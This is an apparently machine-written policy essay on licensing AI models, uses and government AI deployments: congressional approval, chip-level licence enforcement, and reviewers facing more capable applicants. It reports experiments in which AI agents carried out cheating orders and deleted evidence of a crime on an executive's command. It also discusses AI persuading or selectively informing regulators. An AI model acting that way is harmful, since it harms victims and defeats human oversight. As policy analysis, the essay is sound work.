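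The Cato Institute concedes that a licensing process set up by Congress would avoid some of this. An agency would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals, and Congress would define its powers. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. The institute considers that approach worse than formal licensing, although it rejects both. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory, transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

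The secrecy of the 2026 system is therefore a poor argument against a statute that requires openness. The system does suggest that the government can quickly control a handful of leading developers, at least when they want to stay on good terms with it. There is almost no evidence on whether official tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, because the government has not published any results. If officials didn't know what would make a model safe enough, a statute requiring them to publish their criteria would not have given them criteria that work.

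### Statutory authority and free speech

A president probably can't set up a permanent licensing system for AI without Congress. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no plausible basis in a statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Export control law gives the government some authority over foreign access, but it was not written as a safety review for models that Americans use. The June directive left that question open because Anthropic settled the matter in talks.

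Even with a statute, a developer could argue that the licence violates the First Amendment's free speech protections. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and the government treated it as a weapon that needed an export licence. A district court held in 1996 that the program's source code was speech, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court did not extend this ruling to code that only a machine can read, and it later withdrew its opinion, so the case does not bind other courts.

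Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and what people write with the model's help, but not the model's weights. They expect courts to accept a licence for releasing models as long as the law includes procedural safeguards. Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend in court, since the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

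The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, could cause problems of their own for AI licensing. The Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, and must go to court and prove its case to stop a film. If courts applied this to AI, the burden of proof would return to the government, and a slow agency would lose by default. The Court has since been more lenient with permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech, so a law based only on what a model can do, and not on the opinions it expresses, would have a better chance of being upheld. Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, gives the free-speech problem as one reason to regulate developers instead of models.

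Mark and Scher think licensing could survive constitutional challenges and still fail because agencies take too long to write rules. An agency could publish general standards and update its technical tests more often, but Congress would have to allow that in the statute.

### Cost, concentration and competition from abroad

The Cato Institute expects any agency that can approve models to become politicized and captured. It also warns that uncertainty about approval harms businesses around the world that rely on these models. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* adds that the largest developers may like the present arrangement because they help design the framework and can expect to become trusted partners, while smaller companies have to work out how to get in.

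Exempting small developers and publishing the criteria would answer part of this objection, but neither would make up for a slow review. Salvador assumed that developers released a new generation of models every one or two years. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about five months. A three-month review takes up an eighth of the time a model stays competitive if that time is two years, but 60% if it is five months. Reviewing models during training, or shortening the review for small changes to an approved model, would reduce the loss.

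Wrongly approving a model is more serious if its weights are published. An agency would have to assume that users will remove any safety training, so Salvador would have evaluators try to remove it before the agency approves such a release. This test is stricter than the one for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, and some useful open models would fail it. Supporters of open models can fairly complain about this, because outside researchers and small companies benefit most from them. But the agency could exempt models that are no more dangerous than those already available, since banning them would achieve little.

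Foreign developers are a more serious obstacle. The best models with published weights are Chinese and are only months behind the American leaders. If the United States refused to license a model, people could soon download something similar from abroad. A refusal would only delay the danger, but a delay can still be useful. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, a few months would give companies time to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. This is part of the purpose of the June order, which sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such fixes.

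Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe began with looser drug standards than America and moved towards the American ones. Some people fear that strict American rules on AI would instead drive development to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell also think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs, because a drug approved abroad mostly stays there, while the harm from a dangerous model can cross borders at once.

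### Enforcing a ban through computing hardware

Software is easy to hide, but training a large model takes a lot of equipment. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would therefore take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 32,000 chips working for three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would use between 32 and 64 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Chip sales, cloud computing contracts and electricity connections all leave records, so an agency could find most runs of this size even if the developer said nothing.

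To help inspectors check what a data centre is doing, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they hold in memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints. The developer could then prove that it had trained only the model it reported, without handing over everything on its computers.

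A stricter option is to make chips that run only with a valid licence. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND described how this could work. The regulator would issue a digitally signed licence for a particular chip and a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, count down the allowance as it worked, and stop or slow down when the allowance ran out. The owner would then have to ask for another licence. Officials would not have to discover and stop an unlicensed run, as they do under ordinary rules, because it would stop by itself. A smuggled chip would soon become useless.

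The method depends on chips that their owners cannot tamper with, which is hard to achieve when the owner may be a government with its own chip engineers. Millions of advanced chips without such a lock are already in use, so the method would take years to have much effect. Chips also can't easily distinguish training a dangerous model from forecasting the weather, so the licence would mainly control who can compute and how much. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a company's or a country's computers by refusing to renew them. Nvidia has publicly opposed building "kill switches" into its chips, partly because hackers might learn to use them.

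Hardware controls would work best for large training runs. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, the run in the example would take 3,200 chips, which is much easier to overlook. Running a finished model takes even less computing, and many published models run on a single server with eight chips. A developer can also use an unapproved model internally in a data centre that serves ordinary customers. To detect that, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company or employees willing to report it. Salvador recommends stronger legal protection for employees who do so.

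## Licensing what people and governments do with AI

A model that passes every safety test can still help its owner do harm. Suppose a property developer tells its AI to write a truthful, well-argued objection to every planning application a rival files. Each objection is lawful, and a licensing agency would probably count the model's accuracy and obedience in its favour. Together, the objections could delay new housing in a town for years. Refusing to license the model would prevent this, but it would also stop residents from using the model to oppose one bad building.

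The danger here comes from an AI-wielding actor, meaning a person, company or government that uses AI that obeys its instructions to pursue its aims. To control what such actors do, a licensing rule would have to require approval for the use of the AI, the user or the act itself.

### How readily AI obeys

Researchers have measured how often AI carries out a bad instruction, which is one part of this problem. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people write instructions for an agent that would either report die rolls, where higher numbers paid more, or declare income for tax. Other people and four AI models then received the instructions. When the instructions asked for outright cheating, the human agents complied about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 60% of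 the time in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The gap between people and models is large, though the stakes were small and the models are now old.

The same experiments suggest that a rule against giving harmful orders would be hard to enforce, because people can get a machine to lie without explicitly ordering it to. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reports to a machine by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

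In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) simulated a much more serious crime. An AI agent monitoring messages at a fictional company reads that an employee who found evidence of fraud went to meet the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then orders the agent to delete the employee's messages. Of 16 models, each tested ten times, 12 deleted evidence at least half the time. The other four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Developers can therefore train a model to refuse such orders, but a customer who wants a model that obeys may be able to find one.

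Both studies tested dishonest or criminal orders. A harmful but lawful plan gives a model less reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues found that language models' safeguards mostly reacted to openly harmful requests and rarely interfered when the task looked like an ordinary attempt to get a high score.

One remedy, which O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Law-Following AI*, is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. They fear the alternative of "AI henchmen" that obey their principals even when the orders are illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) replies that developers can't write legality into a trained model as they would into ordinary software, because its behaviour does not reduce to fixed rules. Even a model that never broke the law would still write the property developer's objections, because they are legal.

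### Licences for uses, users and acts

A licence for a high-risk use permits some applications of a technology and forbids the rest. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) illustrates this with research on people who had searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease on Bing. A machine-learning system could distinguish them from other users by tiny tremors in their mouse movements. A regulator could license doctors to draw this inference for early diagnosis, and refuse a licence to a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against people who might fall ill. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a licence for the model could not permit one use and forbid the other.

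Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, high-risk AI would be presumed illegal until its provider showed that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. Audits and renewals would follow. Regulators could begin with the largest companies, for example those whose AI affects more than a million people. Malgieri and Pasquale would lighten the duties of small companies instead of exempting them, because a small start-up can also be dangerous, for example if it scores students. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a more specific authorization for each deployment, which would state where the system may operate, for what purpose and under what conditions.

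Malgieri and Pasquale favor prior approval partly because a later ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika after many people had come to rely on them, and some users suffered distress. This shows that acting late can cause harm, although the evidence is only two cases from one country.

The user of a general-purpose model can change its use by typing a different sentence, which weakens use licences. That is much easier than selling an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. Use licences should therefore work best when the use leaves traces outside the model, such as the cameras and database of faces used in facial recognition, or affects people who will notice and complain.

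Officials could license the person or firm using the AI. They would check the applicant's record, competence and security, as they do for drivers and pilots, and could withdraw the licence for misconduct. Requiring a licence from everyone who uses a chatbot would be absurd, so licences would have to be limited to the most dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Licensing users can exclude known criminals and careless companies. But officials would learn little about what a respectable applicant plans to do, and the property developer in the example would probably get a licence. An applicant with a bad record could also act through someone with a good one.

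The third design requires approval for the act itself, and much of it already exists. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) observes that the rules for high-risk industries tend to require people to get government permission before they start, report regularly and follow safety requirements. Opening a bank legally requires authorization, whether a person or an AI wrote the business plan. An airline needs approval for its aircraft and its operations. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the people who handle them must pass a security check.

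When the law requires approval for particular acts, officials don't have to know whether anyone used AI. They can also intervene at the point where a plan needs something scarce and visible, such as a laboratory or a banking licence. But legislators chose which acts need approval by considering what human planners were likely to do. A more capable planner may reach the same end through acts that don't need approval, including combinations of acts that are harmless alone. Existing reviews also focus on older dangers. A bank regulator checks whether a new bank can absorb losses, but may never ask what the bank's AI will do to customers who can't tell when it is manipulating them.

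When causing harm requires special materials or facilities, strengthening the existing approval rules seems the best place to start, because the agencies that run them already have staff, legal powers and long records of enforcement. Licensing the use of AI adds most where the harm lies in decisions about people, many of them made by governments, such as whom to hire, watch or arrest.

### Requiring Congress to approve government AI

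In the United States, government contracts with private companies now set some of the limits on how the government uses AI. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue that the government's dependence on private AI moves policy from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, with no public input. Their example is Anthropic, which refused to let the Department of Defense use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute led to the company's designation as a supply chain risk, which a federal judge temporarily blocked in March 2026.

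Congress has begun to write its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval in July. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the effort but found important gaps in its protection of civilians. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Requiring a human to be in charge does not by itself give Congress a say over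 which AI system that human uses.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes giving Congress a say over such deployments. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where AI is most open to abuse. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment. A statute would then ban AI from those functions by default.

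To use AI in one of them, the executive branch would develop a system and brief the relevant congressional committees on its progress. It would then submit a proposal with a technical description, test results and safeguards. The proposal would also state who could operate the system, for what purposes, and which later changes were allowed. Congress could negotiate and amend these terms before voting on an ordinary bill. If the president signed the bill, or Congress overrode a veto, only that system would be exempt from the ban.

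O'Keefe's first reason is that obedient AI would remove a check on the president. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and a duty to obey the law. They also lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist illegal orders. An AI system does not fear prison or worry about its reputation. A single system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so it could do more damage than one bad official. The Senate already confirms the heads of departments, and O'Keefe thinks Congress should have a similar role in choosing AI systems that could matter as much.

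He gives the example of an AI system that searches for crimes and recommends whom to prosecute. It would combine data the government already holds or can buy, such as security camera footage and mortgage applications, and would probably find thousands of offences that nobody had noticed. A government could then examine its opponents thoroughly and ignore its friends, and a defendant would find it very hard to prove selective prosecution.

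The second reason is that Congress can't write rules for everything in advance. O'Keefe, who helped propose law-following AI, still wants bright-line rules but accepts that a clever system could obey every law and exploit the gaps. Good judgement is also hard to define in a statute. Legislators can more easily assess a particular system, much as senators assess a nominee's record and character at a confirmation hearing.

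Experiments by Köbis and colleagues partly support the first reason, because people refused most requests to cheat and AI agents carried out most of them. But the people were strangers doing a small online task, not officials with careers to protect. The claim that a government would use obedient AI to repress its opponents still rests on argument rather than direct evidence, though governments have an obvious incentive to do it.

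### Exemptions, penalties and precedents

O'Keefe proposes that Congress approve two categories in advance. The first is systems unlikely to pose a severe risk to liberty. These might include narrow AI, which performs a limited task and so is unlikely to displace many civil servants. The second is testing and development, because an agency cannot propose a well-specified system unless it can build one first.

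Both exemptions could become loopholes. Facial recognition is usually a narrow system, yet it is one of Malgieri and Pasquale's main examples of a use that should be illegal without a licence. An agency could also call a large operation a test, as the company behind thalidomide did. O'Keefe considers this second danger a manageable drafting problem. A limit on how many real people a test may affect would help.

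Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would companies that wilfully helped them. O'Keefe compares this with the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. He models the ban itself on the Posse Comitatus Act, which prohibits using the regular military for domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.

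These precedents show that Congress can forbid executive actions by default, but they are weaker evidence that the penalties work. Prosecutors have almost never charged anyone under either act. In June 2025 President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles, and in September a federal judge ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act there. An appeals court soon put the ruling on hold. The two laws may still deter officials who want to obey them, and government lawyers take the spending limits seriously.

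The list of Protected Use Cases could also miss serious abuses. Staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, relied on ChatGPT's outputs to end more than 1,400 grants, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*. A court later held the cuts unconstitutional because they penalized disfavoured ideas and singled out grants that mentioned a particular race or gender. O'Keefe's candidates for the list do not include awarding grants, and he would exempt many agencies entirely. A longer list would catch more abuses like this, but it would also bring routine office software before Congress.

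### A gridlocked approving body

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too divided and has too little expertise to make these decisions. He replies that the alternative is worse, because he finds it hard to imagine the executive branch automating itself safely without closer oversight. He also points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations, and that Congress still takes a close interest in major defence purchases.

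O'Keefe would also create a Congressional AI Research Office. It would have technical experts and secure computers, so that members could try out prototypes and staff could examine classified systems. Each party would have its own staff there, with protected funding for the minority, and the parties would share some nonpartisan staff. He concedes that this is unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber".

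He could have added that gridlock does less damage under a ban than under a permissive rule. If Congress does nothing today, the executive can go ahead and use AI. Under his proposal, people would keep doing the work, as they do now. Gridlock could still do harm, though. If an AI system could find kidnapped children faster than detectives can, a deadlocked Congress would block it for reasons unrelated to its safety.

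The opposite danger is that Congress approves systems too readily because the president's party controls it. A majority in either chamber can stop a system before it is approved by voting against the bill, but revoking an approval would take another law. If the president vetoed that bill, an override would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. O'Keefe mentions expiry dates as an option for particularly risky systems. The difficulty of revoking an approval is a good reason to give every approval an expiry date, so that the president has to win a new vote to keep the system running.

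### Applicants more capable than their reviewers

Drug companies usually know more than the FDA about their own products, but both sides employ people of similar ability. A company or government with very capable AI could have a much larger advantage over its regulator. The table lists four forms this advantage might take.

| What the applicant could do | What the reviewer could do | Support for the reviewer's answer |
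|---|---|---|
| Out-argue the reviewers | Rely on measurements, and have another AI argue against approval | Small experiments |
| Choose what the reviewers see | Set the tests and run them itself | Economic theory and experience with car emissions |
| Act faster than the reviewers decide | Keep the ban in force, then limit the volume of approved activity | Long experience with drugs for the ban, argument for the limit |
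| Influence who appoints the reviewers | Divide the decision among several bodies | Argument only |

The reviewer's main advantage is that the applicant bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer can refuse a plan without finding a flaw in it, however well the applicant argues. But refusing everything would turn the licence into a prohibition, so the reviewer still needs evidence that separates harmless plans from harmful ones, and it should give arguments less weight as AI gets better at making them. Suppose nine out of ten proposed plans are harmless, and a very capable AI can write a convincing case for 99% of the harmless plans and 95% of the harmful ones. A convincing case should then raise the reviewer's confidence that a plan is harmless only from 90% to 90.4%. If the applicant instead had to pass an independent measurement, and 99% of harmless plans and 5% of harmful ones would pass,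 a pass should raise that confidence to 99.4%.

Some evidence suggests that AI can already out-argue people. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people while having access to a few personal facts about them. GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side was more persuasive than the other. Its opponents were members of the public discussing social and political questions, so trained reviewers might do better, but newer models might also be more persuasive than GPT-4.

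An approving body can also use AI to argue against the application. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The judges could see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so part of the gain may have come from this check on the evidence. The questions also had known answers, whereas nobody can look up whether a new surveillance system will be abused in five years.

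Applicants can also mislead a reviewer with documents that are all true, by leaving out unfavourable evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that scepticism can overcome this problem. If the reviewer assumes the worst about anything left out, an applicant with good results does best to reveal them. This works only if the reviewer knows what evidence the applicant could have supplied, and a reviewer who does not understand a plan may not know that. Regulators learned from Volkswagen that it helps to run their own tests, but a reviewer can do this only if it can work out what to test.

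Speed matters more after approval than before it, because even a fast applicant has to wait to be approved. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and inspectors check it every 90 days, it can make 900,000 decisions before anyone notices a fault. Limiting it to 100 a day until the first inspection would reduce this to 9,000. O'Keefe similarly suggests that Congress, as it gained confidence, could expand a system's permitted scale.

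The hardest advantage to counter is influence over the approving body. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and will help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern them. An actor with such agents could use them to draft bills, fund campaigns and persuade voters to elect someone who will appoint friendlier reviewers. Companies already do much of this lawfully with human staff. Requiring consent from several bodies whose members are appointed at different times would slow this kind of influence, but an argument that persuades one body may persuade them all.

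The approving agency's own AI may also be less independent than it looks. If the agency rents its model from the company whose application it is reviewing, or from another company that trained its model in a similar way, the agency and the applicant may overlook the same danger. The agency can reduce this risk by using several models from different developers. It can also demand evidence that is easier to check than to produce, such as a mathematical proof that a program cannot exceed its permissions, although no such proof exists that a political or commercial plan will do no harm.

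A reviewer that falls far behind will have to refuse most of what it can't understand. Refusal is tolerable when people already do the job reasonably well, as with criminal prosecutions, but much less so for a treatment that would save lives, because patients are left without treatment.

### Speech, trade and association

Many harmful plans consist entirely of acts that a free society allows without prior approval. The property developer's AI, for example, writes letters to a planning authority. Other plans might involve buying shares, hiring people, starting a political party or persuading customers to leave a rival. A government that required approval for all of these would control nearly everything its citizens do together.

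In the United States, the Constitution rules out much of this licensing. Texas once required union organizers to get a card from the state before they asked workers to join. A union leader deliberately asked workers to join without getting a card, and in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) the Supreme Court overturned his punishment. Ordinary trade has less constitutional protection, but India's experience is a good reason not to license all of it. From the 1950s until 1991, companies in much of Indian industry needed a government licence to open a factory, expand it or make a new product. Economists widely blame the system for slow growth and corruption.

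Malgieri and Pasquale think this leaves room for licensing particular uses of AI. They compare a licence with a parade permit, which balances the marchers' rights against the public's need for safe streets. They also cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed a First Amendment right to collect and analyse faces without complying with an Illinois privacy law. In 2021 a state court held that the law was neutral about the content of speech and applied a less demanding test than it would to censorship. For decades, American law has also restricted what lenders may consider in a credit score. Malgieri and Pasquale expect weaker free-speech objections in the European Union, Canada and Australia.

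These examples support requiring a license for a face-scanning system at a protest, but not for the protest itself. If a person or organization using AI does harm mainly through persuasion, a legislature will have to rely on other rules, such as limits on campaign spending, competition law or a duty to disclose who is behind a message. All of these rules allow whatever they don't forbid, so people can search them for loopholes.

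### Governments that ignore their own bans

A licensing law is harder to enforce against a government than against a company, because the government may control the prosecutors. The American president can fire the attorney general and pardon federal crimes. O'Keefe's criminal penalties would therefore do little to deter an employee who expected a pardon. Contractors may be more cautious, because they have shareholders and will probably want to work for the next administration too.

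Congress could make the ban less dependent on prosecutors by keeping evidence from unapproved AI systems out of court, as American law already does with the contents of illegal wiretaps. An agency would gain little from using an unapproved system if the case then collapsed. This would work for investigations and prosecutions, but not for intelligence that officials never intend to use in court.

Law-following AI could also help enforce the ban. If a model refused to work in a protected function without statutory approval, officials who wanted to break the ban would first have to retrain or replace the model. That would take time and involve more people, any of whom might object or tell a journalist. But a government that held the model's weights could do this privately, and many models in Rivasseau's simulation would probably have complied without retraining.

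A government can also change the ban lawfully. New Zealand's parliament closed an approval route for recreational drugs within a year, with little consultation, and a legislature could open one just as fast. Prime ministers in parliamentary systems usually have a majority, so a vote is less of a check on them than it would be in a divided Congress. In a dictatorship, there is no independent body to approve or refuse a request. Approval therefore seems most useful against governments that mostly obey the law but are tempted to stretch it, and it offers little protection against one that has stopped obeying the courts.

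### Who gets the best AI

The simplest way to keep reviewers ahead of applicants is to give reviewers better AI than anyone else is allowed to use. A government could reserve the strongest models for its regulators, or allow only licensed companies to use them. Regulators could then search their own rules for gaps before anyone else does.

A government that used these models to draft regulations could also use them to plan a campaign, investigate its critics or write laws that nobody outside government could fully analyse. People who wanted to check its work would have weaker tools. In O'Keefe's example, the prosecutor's AI finds thousands of offences, and a defence lawyer with a much worse model has to show that the choice of defendants was political.

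Exclusive access would also give licensed companies an advantage that could compound. Suppose the best AI cuts a licensed company's costs by 2% a month, while an older model cuts an unlicensed competitor's by 1%. After three years, the licensed company's costs would be about 31% lower than its competitor's. It could spend some of that difference on keeping licences hard to get.

This argument is mostly theoretical so far, because exclusive access to leading models has been brief. The organizations chosen for early access to GPT-5.6 got it only 12 days before the public. A short lead is easier to justify than a permanent one, especially if the chosen organizations use it to fix flaws that the model could exploit. Open criteria would also help, because any company that met the security requirements could then get a licence.

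If regulators do need stronger models than the public has, courts, legislators and defence lawyers need access to them too. O'Keefe's research office, with its guaranteed staff for the minority party, would provide this access on a small scale within Congress. The order of the rules also matters. If a country restricts private AI before it restricts its government's use, the people who would have to approve the limits on the government may already hold the best AI and have little reason to accept them.
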